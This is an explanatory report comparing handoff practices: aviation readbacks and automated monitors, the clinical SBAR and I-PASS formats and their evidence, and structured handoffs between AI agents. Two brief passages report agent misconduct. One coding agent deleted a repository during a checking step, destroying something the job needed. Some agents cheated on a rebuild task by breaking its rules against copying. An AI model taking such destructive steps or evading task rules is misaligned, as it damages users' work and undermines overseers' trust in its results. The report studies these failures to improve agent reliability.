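With *w* = 0.2, the false alarms create about 59 new misunderstandings, raising the total from 110 to 169. Above *w* = 0.31, the readback does more harm than good. A checker should therefore point to the line in the source that the readback seems to contradict and ask the receiver to look again, instead of ordering a change.

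Each readback also takes time and money. If one costs €0.02 in computing and prevents a misunderstanding 0.9 per cent of the time, it pays for itself once a misunderstanding costs more than about €2.20. But if a person must check every objection, at €3 each, the threshold rises to about €15, even if no false alarm causes an error. A readback is easy to justify before a large payment, but not before a database search that the agent can repeat for free.

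*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of a related kind of checking. It compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to check their work, using seven models. On one set of tasks, review by a separate model that started with a fresh context raised the share solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost. Rejecting the agent's first claim to be finished and sending it back to work raised the share by 2.1 to 6.0 points, but most versions of this cost at least 1.6 times as much. Checking can also cause failures. One agent deleted a repository to prepare for another test, which removed a part the job needed, and it failed a task it passed without the instruction to check.

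These checks cover finished work, so they can't show how much a readback before the work would help. They do suggest that the checker should be separate from the agent it checks.

### When sender and receiver share an error

If an orchestrator has misread the manager's instructions, it compares the subagent's readback with its own misreading. A subagent built on the same model may well share that misreading, and the orchestrator will then confirm it.

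The model can include this if *e* is split into misunderstandings both agents share and those on which they differ. A readback can catch only the second group. If half of the 2 per cent is shared, the earlier values of *r* and *c* leave 1.55 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent.

Using a different model for the subagent should reduce the misreadings it shares with the orchestrator, but it won't eliminate them. Yang and colleagues tested five models from different families, and the main cause of misreading in all five was a question that didn't state what form the answer should take. For an important job, it's better to let the checker see the user's original words, so that it doesn't depend on the orchestrator's version.

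However, two copies of the same model don't always agree. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents playing puzzle games, in which a planner set goals and an actor carried them out. Each agent described the current situation by filling in the same fixed fields without seeing the other's answers, and code compared the two descriptions. They conflicted at 26.5 per cent of handoffs when both agents ran Claude Opus 5, and at 41.6 per cent when both ran GPT-5.6-sol. Most of the conflict came from reading images. When the agents received the situation as text, the rates fell to 9.6 and 2.5 per cent respectively.

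Chance accounts for only part of this disagreement. Li and colleagues also asked each agent the same question repeatedly, and the planner and actor disagreed with each other more than either disagreed with itself. An agent's role and context seem to affect what it treats as fact, so comparing answers from two copies of the same model can still catch errors.

### The nearest thing to a trial

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have given the same agents the same jobs with and without a readback before they act. PARLEY's prompt included an instruction to confirm shared understanding, but it also added five other instructions. The comparison by Li and colleagues comes closest to such a trial.

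They found at least one conflict about the facts in 85 per cent of the failed games they analysed. In one, the actor took a box to be one column further right than it was, pushed right twice and made the puzzle unsolvable. The planner's goal was sound and the actor was trying to follow it, so a verbatim readback of the goal would not have revealed the error.

Their remedy is to pause the game whenever the two descriptions conflict. The harness shows both agents the disputed fields, the agents look again and discuss, and code compares their new answers. They repeat this until they agree or reach a limit on discussion. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the related GPT-5.6-terra as actor, the agents completed 54.4 per cent of one set of tasks, up from 38.6 per cent. The next-best method in the comparison reached 47.7 per cent.

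Correct facts also made agents more likely to hand a job back. When the planner set an impossible goal, GPT-5.6-sol as actor reported the problem 0.4 per cent of the time, rising to 94.5 per cent after it received the relevant facts. Random facts in the same format made no difference. This suggests that some agents that continue with a bad instruction have misread the situation, and that a general rule to speak up would not have helped them.

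In the refund job, the orchestrator and subagent could each fill in a short form before any money moved, with the field "wholesale orders: include, exclude or not stated". The orchestrator would enter "exclude", based on its conversation with the manager, and the subagent would have to enter "not stated". If the harness treated the mismatch as a conflict, the form would expose the omission, provided that someone had thought to include the field and the orchestrator remembered the manager's remark. Li and colleagues tested agents that looked at the same scene, so we don't yet know how well this works when one agent has information the other lacks.

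### Checking the decision against the requirements

Code can also compare an agent's decision with a list of requirements. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on small invented business tasks, such as granting access to a system or setting up payments. Each request contained two mandatory requirements, some preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. Only one agent, the orchestrator, read the request. It wrote a handoff for two worker agents, which each proposed part of the answer, and for a merger agent, which combined the proposals into a decision.

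The handoff was free text, structured fields in JSON (a common data format), or a manifest. In a manifest, the orchestrator quotes each requirement exactly from the request and adds a condition that code can evaluate. Code removes any item whose quotation isn't in the request, and later tests the merger's decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the merger gets one chance to repair it. If it fails again, the system refuses to act. Another arm used JSON, with a language model checking the decision.

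Chen and colleagues also signed some manifests. Signing protects a manifest against deliberate tampering in transit, but not against a requirement the orchestrator got wrong beforehand.

The two kinds of checker can be compared directly in 61 cases where the merger's first decision broke a requirement after an agent had received a misleading note, because both saw the same manifest and the same decision. The deterministic check caught 78.7 per cent of the violations and the model checker caught 59.0 per cent. The deterministic check also raised far fewer false alarms on ordinary runs. The catch rates correspond to the product *rc* in the earlier model. Because the deterministic check is run in code, its *c* is practically 1, so the violations it missed could not be detected from the manifest.

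Chen and colleagues traced the problem to the first step, in which the orchestrator extracts the requirements. Using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the orchestrator recovered 85.1 per cent of the requirements. Only three of 149 items had a quotation that wasn't in the request, but 54 of the 139 items that code kept were preferences that the orchestrator had recorded as mandatory. When Chen and colleagues supplied a perfect manifest, no decision broke a requirement.

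Results for runs without interference differed sharply between models. Each cell in the table gives the share of runs that ended in a decision breaking a requirement, then the share that ended in a correct decision. The remaining runs ended without a decision.

| Handoff | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% / 37.5% | not tested | not tested |
| JSON | 56.2% / 43.8% | 2.8% / 97.2% | 8.3% / 91.7% |
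| JSON with model checker | 18.8% / 35.4% | 0% / 100% | 5.6% / 91.7% |
| Manifest with code check | 14.6% / 47.9% | 11.1% / 63.9% | 16.7% / 77.8% |
| Perfect manifest | 0% / 60.4% | not tested | not tested |

For Qwen3-8B, both checkers removed most of the bad decisions, mainly by refusing to act, and the share of correct decisions barely changed. The other two models were already reliable with plain JSON. The manifest did not make them more reliable, and they completed less work with it. With gpt-oss-20b, the orchestrator produced no usable manifest in eight of 36 tasks. In other runs, code enforced a requirement that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly. The small rise in bad decisions for these two models could be chance, since Chen and colleagues didn't test it statistically, but the loss of completed work with gpt-oss-20b is too large to be chance.

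A further check tested the manifest before anyone used it. Code searched the request for words such as "must" and refused to continue if the manifest failed to cover a sentence containing one, or if it listed a preference as a requirement. Bad decisions in ordinary runs fell to zero for two models and to 2.8 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. However, the check also rejected 45.8 per cent of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2 per cent with gemma-4-12b and 11.1 per cent with gpt-oss-20b. Some of these would have gone wrong anyway, and correct decisions fell by at most 8.3 points. The test requests all came from one generator. Real requests are less uniform, so a word list would probably do worse on them.

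The models were small, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the strongest ones. Still, the table is a good reason to measure how often agents break requirements before adding a check. A strict check helps a lot if agents fail in half of their jobs, but if they fail in 3 per cent, the check's own errors can outnumber the ones it catches. When the source is already structured data, like the €200 threshold in the shop's database, no model has to extract it, which avoids most of the check's errors.

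### Automated monitors of pilots' readbacks

Aviation researchers are working on using language models to check readbacks between people. The model checks whether two short texts mean the same thing, much as an orchestrator does with an agent's readback.

*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a small trained classifier with a general language model. The system finds earlier exchanges that resemble the controller's instruction and gives them to the model as examples. The model compares the purpose and key values of the instruction and the readback, explains any mismatch and suggests a correction. The classifier also picks out exchanges that fit none of the known types, so the system doesn't force them into one. SCOPE classified 91.05 per cent of exchanges correctly and corrected 96.63 per cent of the faulty readbacks.

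The data were partly synthetic, and live traffic contains far fewer errors than most test sets. On Cardosi's en route recordings, pilots made errors in 0.76 per cent of clearances. At that rate, a monitor that catches 91 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 9 per cent of correct readbacks would catch 69 of the 76 errors in 10,000 clearances. It would also raise about 890 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 14 would be real. Deng and colleagues note that HAAWAII, an earlier European project, faced this trade-off between coverage and false alarms when it monitored flights in Icelandic airspace. A checker would have the same problem with AI agents that rarely misunderstand each other.

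A single accuracy figure also gives harmless and dangerous errors equal weight. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 1,000 readbacks for *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, with 100 for each of ten types. Three types are correct, including readbacks with filler words or an unusual number format. The others contain errors such as a wrong altitude, a swapped call sign ("BAW132" for "BAW123") or a missing condition, as when "climb FL250 before ALPHA" becomes "climb FL250". One of their measures, the dangerous downgrade rate, is the share of all readbacks that a model rates as less serious than they are.

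They also tested how well models extract the contents of an instruction, scoring the answers with weights based on ratings from 40 air traffic controllers. An answer that was right except for the altitude, flight level 250 instead of 240, scored 0.68 with an ordinary weighted average. Chang and colleagues instead used a geometric average, which multiplies the parts together so that one wrong or missing essential part sharply lowers the whole score. The same answer then scored 0.02. The geometric score also agreed better with controllers' judgements of whether an answer was acceptable, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.44 for a standard accuracy measure. In the refund job, this kind of score would fail a readback that had the date, hours and currency right but left out the finance lead's approval.

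## Structuring the handoff between clinicians: SBAR and I-PASS

A readback can only confirm what the sender has said. If the night doctor forgets to mention that Mr Hale's scan result is due at nine, the day doctor can repeat the whole handoff perfectly and still not know to look for it. SBAR (the four-part format the nurse used on the telephone) and I-PASS (the five-part format for handing over a patient) are meant to prevent such omissions by giving the speaker fixed headings. The evidence is better for I-PASS, but almost all of it comes from the team that developed the format, and they tested the headings together with a large training programme.

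### From a submarine to a hospital telephone

As a young officer on an American nuclear submarine, Doug Bonacum had to brief the captain after his night shift on anything that might become dangerous. He gave the situation, the background, his assessment and his recommendation. Years later he worked on safety at Kaiser Permanente, a large non-profit American health system, where he, the doctor Michael Leonard and the nurse Suzanne Graham turned the same four steps into a tool for clinicians. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *SBAR Tool* (2017) credits all three and notes that they adapted the tool from the US Navy.

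*The human factor* (Leonard, Graham and Bonacum, 2004) presents SBAR alongside methods from commercial aviation, which had spent 25 years training crews in standard communication and teamwork. In 2000, twelve Kaiser teams from areas such as surgery, intensive care and obstetrics took a three-day course on these methods and tried them in their own work. SBAR proved to be among the most valuable tools. The paper doesn't mention the Navy, but the two accounts are compatible, since the four steps could have come from Navy submarines and the case for standardising from the airlines.

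Other hospitals soon adopted SBAR. OSF Healthcare, an Illinois-based hospital group, introduced it in phases from 2002, using pocket cards and a laminated sheet at every telephone, according to Relias Media's *SBAR checklist can cut risk at patient handoff*. NHS England's *SBAR Implementation and Training Guide* (2017) recommends SBAR for all handoffs and for any call about a patient who is getting worse.

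Bonacum told Relias Media that SBAR was inspired by a 1999 report on medical errors from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. The report is best known for its estimate that errors killed up to 98,000 patients a year. SBAR's creators don't name an accident behind it, whereas the rule on the word "take-off" came after a collision.

SBAR was also meant to help people speak directly to those who outrank them. An ensign ranks far below a submarine's captain, and nurses have traditionally ranked below doctors. Leonard and colleagues report that nurses often remember being told in training that they "don't make diagnoses". Nurses therefore describe the patient at length while the doctor waits impatiently to find out what they want, a style Leonard and colleagues call "hint and hope". SBAR requires the nurse to decide before she calls what she thinks is wrong and what should happen,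 and gives her permission to say so. The KLM flight engineer at Tenerife was hinting when he asked whether Pan Am was clear instead of recommending that they stop.

A difference in rank can still make callers reluctant to recommend something to a doctor, even when the card has a heading for it. Staff at OSF took to SBAR quickly but were hesitant to make recommendations, so OSF encouraged doctors to ask for one when the caller left it out.

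### How much harm poor communication causes

Leonard and colleagues base their case for change on 2,455 "sentinel events" that hospitals had reported to the Joint Commission. A sentinel event is one that unexpectedly kills or seriously harms a patient, or could have done. Investigators named communication failure as the primary root cause of more than 70 per cent, and about three-quarters of the patients died. Handoffs were also becoming more frequent, because American hospitals had limited junior doctors' working hours in July 2003. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 15 handoffs in a five-day stay. The Joint Commission made better handoffs a national patient safety goal in 2006.

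The 70 per cent figure was a good reason to look at communication, but it doesn't measure how much harm poor communication causes. The events were those hospitals reported, not a random sample. Investigators also knew that something had gone badly wrong, and in hindsight they can nearly always find something somebody could have said. Without a similar review of patients who did well, we don't know how often the same lapses did no harm.

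Handoffs are only one part of communication, and their effect is hard to isolate. The 2025 review *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues) quotes an earlier finding that handoff failures typically contribute to a cascade of failures and are seldom the sole cause of harm. Suppose a patient gets a second dose of a blood thinner because the night doctor didn't mention the first. The day doctor could have caught the error by reading the drug chart, and the pharmacist could have noticed it too. Because any one of the three could have prevented the harm, the shares of harm that investigators attribute to different causes can add up to more than 100 per cent.

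The claim has also changed as papers have repeated it. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* attributes 80 per cent of serious medical errors to ineffective handoffs. *SBAR Method for Improving Well-Being in the Internal Medicine Unit* uses the same figure for the share of all adverse events in which a lack of communication was one factor. *Healthcare Professionals’ Implementation of SBAR to Reduce Safety Incidents* (2026) opens by stating that communication failures cause most serious medical errors.

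The figure for malpractice claims is much lower. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, the full report behind the review by McCarthy and colleagues, cites a Joint Commission estimate that communication failures were at least partly responsible for 30 per cent of claims and more than 1,700 deaths over five years. Claims are no better as a sample, because many injured patients never sue. But because the figures differ so much, a hospital shouldn't expect a new handoff format to remove most of its harm.

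### Mr Hale in SBAR

Under the guidelines in the *SBAR Tool*, a nurse should examine the patient herself and read the latest notes before calling the doctor. She should have the chart to hand, with the patient's medications, allergies, vital signs and code status (whether staff should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops). If the doctor doesn't answer, she should try again within five minutes, using every available means of contact.

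The table compares these guidelines with the nurse's call about Mr Hale.

| Field | What the nurse should give | What she said | What she left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Her name, the unit, the patient and room; the problem, when it started and how severe it is | Her name and ward; Mr Hale in bed 12, short of breath for half an hour | How severe it was, which came out later in the call |
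| Background | Reason for and date of admission; medications, allergies and fluids; vital signs; test results with times and earlier values; code status | He is 68 and had a hip replacement two days ago | Nearly everything else on the list |
| Assessment | What she thinks is wrong | Oxygen level down to 86 per cent, perhaps a clot in the lung | Nothing essential |
| Recommendation | What she wants | "Come and see him now. Shall I start oxygen?" | What she will do if the doctor is delayed |

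The call was enough to bring the doctor to the bedside, but the doctor would soon need the missing information. Patients usually get a drug to prevent clots after a hip replacement, and the doctor needs to know about the last dose before ordering a stronger treatment. The usual scan for a clot in the lung uses an injected dye, so the doctor also needs to know about allergies and kidney function. The guidelines list most of these items only as things the background "could include", so a nurse can omit them and still cover all four parts of SBAR.

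Descriptions of SBAR also differ on what belongs in each part. The nurse gave the oxygen level as part of her assessment. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement lists vital signs under background, whereas *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) puts them under assessment and treats a provisional diagnosis as optional. The Institute's version seems better for getting the nurse's opinion, because someone who can fill the assessment with measurements may not go on to give one.

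SBAR has no fields for what to do if the patient's condition changes, who is responsible after the handoff, or the receiver's reply. Some longer versions add a field for the reply. ISBAR3, for example, has extra steps for identification, readback and risk.

### Mr Hale in I-PASS

By eight in the morning, the night doctor has given Mr Hale an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing, and sent him for a scan. The day doctor is about to take over Mr Hale and perhaps 20 other patients. SBAR is awkward here because it was built around one problem and one request. The day doctor first needs to know which patients to worry about, so I-PASS begins with how ill each patient is, commonly graded as "stable", "watcher" or "unstable".

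| Field | What it contains | Mr Hale at eight o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | A grade | Watcher |
| Patient summary | A one-line summary, events before admission, course in hospital, current assessment, plan | 68, hip replacement two days ago; became short of breath overnight; probable clot in the lung; now on oxygen, and had an anticoagulant at five |
| Action list | Tasks, each with a time and a person | Day doctor to check the scan result at nine |
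| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do if it does | If his blood pressure falls, call intensive care; if the wound bleeds, call the surgeon before the next dose |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver's own summary, with questions | The day doctor restates the case and asks about the scan |

In the synthesis, the day doctor might say, "So he's the first one I see. I check the scan at nine, and if there's a clot we carry on. If it's clear, do I stop the anticoagulant?" The night doctor hadn't covered that, because "check the scan" had seemed complete. The day doctor noticed the gap while thinking through the steps, and would probably have missed it if he had only repeated the action list word for word.

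A synthesis is less likely to expose something that neither doctor has in mind, such as an allergy. None of the five headings names allergies or code status, so the sender must remember to include them in the patient summary. The team that developed I-PASS had earlier used a format called SIGNOUT?, which began with "sick or DNR" (do not resuscitate) and ended with "any questions". Dropping "DNR" from the headings is harder to defend than replacing "any questions" with a synthesis. The synthesis is an improvement because a receiver who has confidently misunderstood the case has no questions to ask but may reveal the mistake when summarizing it.

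I-PASS also has no separate field for a recommendation. The receiver will soon be making the decisions, so the sender has less need to ask for a decision.

### What studies of SBAR have found

Müller and colleagues looked for studies that had introduced SBAR on its own, rather than within a larger programme, and had measured harm to patients. They found 11 studies, with 26 outcomes in total. Eight outcomes improved significantly and six did not change significantly. Studies reported improvement in another 11 but gave no statistical test. One outcome, the number of falls in a rehabilitation clinic, got worse, although fewer of the falls were serious. Staff who have just learned a new way to communicate may simply report more minor falls.

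Only one of the 11 studies received a "strong" quality rating. In it, Field and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned nursing homes to use SBAR when nurses telephoned doctors about patients on warfarin, a blood thinner that needs frequent dose adjustments. Patients in the SBAR homes spent 4.5 per cent more time in the target range, but preventable harm from warfarin did not differ significantly. The odds ratio for harm was 0.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.4, which is compatible with either a large benefit or a moderate increase in harm.

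In a controlled study by Randmaa and colleagues (2014), rated "moderate", the share of reported incidents that involved communication errors fell from 31 to 11 per cent after anaesthesia staff began using SBAR.

The other nine studies were rated "weak", and most compared the same place before and after the change, so other changes could have affected the results. The most striking result came from a hospital where nurses used SBAR to call doctors about deteriorating patients. Unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions, while admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8 per 1,000. One would expect this pattern if nurses had begun to call earlier. But two studies of transfers from nursing homes to hospital disagreed. A six-month study found fewer readmissions and avoidable hospital stays, while a 20-month study found no significant difference. Müller and colleagues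 suggest that staff may have gradually stopped using SBAR, but neither study reported whether they had.

Most of this research shows the same gap. A 2021 review of 28 studies by Lo and colleagues, summarised by McCarthy and colleagues, examined fidelity, meaning how closely staff followed SBAR. The studies that measured fidelity mostly did so by scoring audio or video recordings for the elements of SBAR. Large improvements, defined as relative increases of more than 40 per cent, occurred only in classrooms. Improvements in clinical work were small or moderate. For example, if clinicians had covered half of the elements before training, a small improvement would leave them below 60 per cent.

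Ten of the 28 studies measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, but none of those ten measured fidelity or clarity. If one of them found no benefit, we can't tell whether SBAR didn't work or few people on the ward used it.

A randomised trial in seven German intensive care wards used ISBAR3, the version with a readback. Doctors had the checklist on a tablet at every change of shift. In the comparison periods, they used the same tablet with a checklist of less urgent matters, such as insurance and vaccinations, so that the device's novelty would not distort the result. The trial covered 1,038 admissions and found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care. The doctors had received only brief instructions, so the trial is a fair test only of providing a checklist without thorough training.

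### The I-PASS studies

Amy Starmer and colleagues ran the main studies of I-PASS, both of which compared children's wards before and after a change. The first, published in 2013, covered two wards in one hospital and used the SIGNOUT? format. The second, *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014), introduced I-PASS at nine training programmes in the United States and Canada. In these studies, medical errors are failures in the process of care, whether or not they do harm, and preventable adverse events are cases where such an error harms the patient.

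| Study | Admissions | Errors per 100 admissions | Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, two wards | 1,255 | 33.8 before, 18.3 after | 3.3 before, 1.5 after |
| 2014, nine programmes | 10,740 | 24.5 before, 18.8 after | 4.7 before, 3.3 after |

In the larger study, errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable adverse events by 30 per cent. The second drop amounts to about one fewer preventable adverse event for every 70 admissions. Oral handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

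Researchers in both studies looked for errors much more carefully than in most research on handoffs. Dedicated research nurses searched for incidents, and in the 2013 study the doctors who judged the incidents didn't know which period each came from. Allen-Dicker and colleagues report that unpreventable adverse events in that study stayed level, at 1.7 and 1.6 per 100 admissions. If the patients had been healthier in the second period, these events should have become rarer too.

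Three of the nine sites had no statistically significant reduction in errors, and one recorded more errors than before. Falls, infections caught in hospital and errors in procedures did not decrease overall. A better handoff would hardly prevent most of those, but medication errors did not decrease either, which is surprising because doctors pass on medication plans at every change of shift. Errors also fell by only half as much as in the 2013 study, where they fell by 46 per cent. The hospital in that study may have had more easily preventable errors, or its result may have been partly luck.

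Starmer and colleagues tested the five headings together with other changes. In 2014, the junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop, partly on general teamwork, and an hour of role play and simulation, and they studied a computer module on their own. Senior doctors also received training, then observed handoffs and gave feedback using purpose-made forms. A campaign promoted the new practice across each site. The 2013 programme had moved handoffs to a quiet, private room and merged separate handoffs into one for the whole team. Any of these measures could have reduced errors by itself, so a hospital that copies only the headings has no good reason to expect a 23 per cent reduction.

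### Results from other teams

Other teams have had more trouble reducing harm than improving handoffs. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues checked 705 electronic handoffs for *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022). Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of nine targeted elements were still better than before, but readmissions and urinary infections had not fallen significantly. In a family medicine unit that adopted I-PASS, unexpected calls to the ward fell from 54.4 to 36.2 per cent. Recorded errors rose from six to ten, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

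McCarthy and colleagues found two randomised trials of I-PASS, and neither showed a significant effect on patients' outcomes. They argue that measures such as length of stay and preventable deaths are too crude to detect the effect of a better handoff. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain every disappointing result, because preventable adverse events were among the outcomes in the randomised trials of handoff formats that they reviewed. Some trials were also too small. In one Canadian trial with scheduled face-to-face handoffs and lectures, the rate of preventable adverse events was 0.52 times that of the comparison group, but the confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 3.10, which is consistent with anything from a 91 per cent reduction to about three times as many events.

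Allen-Dicker and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of handoffs between hospital doctors. Most used their own format, and only six used I-PASS and six used SBAR. Adverse events fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured them, and errors in three of seven. None of the four studies that measured deaths found a significant improvement. They suggest that programmes work better if they combine training with changes to how handoffs are organised. But the two combined programmes that reduced adverse events were both Starmer's, so the reason could equally be that her team was unusually good at improving handoffs.

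Studies of electronic handoff tools show how results depend on the method. In a before-and-after study by Mueller and colleagues (2016), errors fell by about half after doctors got a new electronic tool without any training programme, but the junior doctors themselves identified the errors. In a randomised trial by Van Eaton and colleagues (2010), there were 5.61 errors per 1,000 patient-days with a tool within the electronic record and 6.33 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

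McCarthy and colleagues searched for evidence on 12 handoff formats. They rated the certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and adverse events as moderate, and the certainty for SBAR as low. They had too little evidence to judge the other formats, none of which had been tested in more than one study or setting. These ratings don't show that I-PASS would work better than SBAR on the same ward, because the I-PASS studies involved only doctors, while most of the SBAR research involved nurses.

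The study designs alone would have earned I-PASS a "low" rating. McCarthy and colleagues raised it to "moderate" partly because there is a convincing explanation of how I-PASS should work, and partly because similar measures had helped in other fields such as air travel. But aviation's own case for phraseology and readbacks rests largely on accidents and recordings rather than trials. Citing the I-PASS rating as independent support for aviation's methods would count some of the same evidence twice.

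The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality also found no study that reported the money or staff a handoff programme requires. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls continued compliance the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites a study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73 to 96 per cent. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* reports that staff at a Sudanese teaching hospital used every element more often after training, but it also describes shortages of supplies and divided information systems, which a handoff format cannot fix.

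### Judgement, relevance and room for questions

A handoff format may make a conversation worse even when clinicians follow it faithfully. They may recite items that don't matter for this patient, leave out a worry that doesn't fit under any heading, or stop talking to each other once they have filled in every box.

Some of this comes from using the format when it isn't needed. John Whittington, the patient safety officer at OSF, told Relias Media that a nurse who calls with a test result the doctor has just asked for needn't go through all of SBAR. OSF had to tell its staff this explicitly.

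When a nurse can see that a patient is in trouble but can't explain why, SBAR might delay her call until she has an assessment, or encourage the doctor to stay away if the assessment sounds weak. Leonard and colleagues, who created SBAR, consider it hazardous to make a doctor's response depend on how well the nurse argues. In Kaiser's maternity units, a nurse or midwife could therefore bypass SBAR by saying "I need you now". The doctor came every time, and any disagreement about whether the call was justified had to wait until later. Leonard and colleagues also cite emergency teams at an Australian hospital, whose top criterion for a call was that a member of staff was worried. Cardiac arrests there fell by 65 per cent, although many things besides that criterion could have contributed.

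Defenders of fixed formats can reply that the headings are a minimum, and that people can still add to them and ask questions. One of Kaiser's own projects shows how that can work. Elderly patients often arrived at nursing homes at night without essential medicines, when nobody who knew them was available. Kaiser's Fontana hospital introduced a checklist at each end, and the nurses at the hospital and the nursing home went through them by telephone. They had to resolve any gaps before 5 p.m., while people who knew the patient were still at work. The patient could not leave until the hospital doctor had completed the checklist.

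The share of patients whose wishes about further hospital care were on record rose from 14 to 89 per cent in about 11 weeks. Other items were less steady, with records of special needs falling from 60 to 19 per cent before recovering to 70. The form made certain questions unavoidable, while the telephone call let the nurses clarify the answers.

The synthesis by receiver step in I-PASS allows for questions, but leaves little time for them. Handoffs in the nine-programme study took two and a half minutes per patient, including any discussion. For a doctor handing over 20 patients, one extra minute each adds 20 minutes to the end of a night shift, and people under that pressure may well treat the minimum as all that is required.

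Clanton and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned junior surgeons to short, focused handoffs, which took 6.7 minutes, or formal face-to-face ones, which took 20.6. There were 17.5 adverse events per 100 admissions with the short handoffs and 15.9 with the formal ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients stayed in hospital slightly longer with the short handoffs, 5.88 days compared with 5.50, a statistically significant difference. The trial gives no strong reason to triple the length of every handoff, but it doesn't show that the extra time is wasted.

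Experienced clinicians might lose more from a fixed script than trainees do, because they have a better sense of what matters. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* leaves open whether I-PASS can be sustained among them. A more detailed format isn't necessarily slower. In a simulation described in *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation*, staff passed on more information in the same amount of time when they used Flex 11, a set of cards covering 11 categories.

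Conversation can also improve the format. When surgical teams at Kaiser in Orange County designed a preoperative briefing, the surgeons first listed what they thought everyone needed to know, and then the rest of the team told them what information they needed. The nurses wanted to know whether the surgeon was on call, because if so, they would have to keep answering the surgeon's pager during the operation. This surprised the surgeons, some of whom had worked with these nurses for years. The teams treated the resulting template as a list of possible topics and used only those that suited the case. By 2004 they were on their third version.

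## Structuring the handoff between AI agents

An agent that takes over half-finished work often has nobody to ask about gaps because the run that started it has ended, so the text and files it receives must contain everything it needs. Fixed headings like those of SBAR and I-PASS can help, but experiments so far suggest that a few clearly worded conditions matter more than a complete set of headings.

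### Four ways to pass on the work

An agent can leave its successor the full history of its messages, tool calls and results. It can also write a free-text summary, fill in a form with fixed fields, or just point to the shared files it was working on.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, compared all four on 75 programming tasks. They stopped a coding agent at 181 points, for example just after it changed a file in response to a failed test. Three open-weight models then continued from each point with each kind of handoff. The successor always got the original task description and the current files. The form had fields for changed files, test results, remaining uncertainty, changes that might need undoing and things to verify. Ordinary code filled in some of the fields from the logs.

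The solved rates and token counts below are for Qwen3.6-27B, which had also done the first part of each task. (A token is a short piece of text, and model providers charge by the token.)

| Handoff | First prompt (median) | Solved | Tokens read over the whole job (median) | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 7,200 characters | 46.4% | 1.63 million | Reasons for changes, failed attempts |
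| Full history | 87,000 characters | 52.5% | 0.81 million | Nothing, but the successor may overlook a line or repeat a mistake |
| Summary | 9,800 characters | 51.4% | 0.60 million | Conditions and exclusions |
| Form | 10,000 characters | 50.8% | 0.66 million | Anything without a field |

If the first agent only points to the files, its successor has to work out why each file changed and run the same tests again, so this saves less work than it first seems to. Agents given the form did no better than those given the summary, with solved rates within 1.2 points of each other for all three models. Two of the models didn't solve significantly more tasks with either kind of note than with the files alone. A record of earlier work helped most after a failed test, raising the solved rate by up to 19.4 points, because the files don't show what the first agent had tried.

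These tasks can't show what happens to a user's conditions, since every successor received the complete original task.

### What summaries drop

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent that ran so long that the harness replaced the history with a summary. One model extracted 269 instructions from the earlier part of the sessions, and another judged whether each was still in the summary. The summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what not to do or touch. The manager's remark about leaving wholesale orders alone would belong to the last group.

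Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what the user prohibited. An agent can also work out a planned feature from half-written code, but it can't tell from the code which folder the user wanted left alone.

In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules. They could not copy the original, use the internet or derive their version from the original. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of these rules and the tenth dropped 1.93, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

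The loss grows because each summary is based on the previous one, so a rule that drops out doesn't come back. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), which tested chains of handoffs on six models, also traces most of the loss to summaries of summaries. A harness could avoid this loss by copying the binding conditions unchanged into every new summary.

Keeping the full log in a file doesn't seem to be enough. When Salle and colleagues gave agents this kind of file as well as the summary, those agents scored no better than agents with only the summary. An agent has to notice that something is missing before it can look for it in the file, just as it does before it can ask for clarification.

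### Conditions that no longer bind

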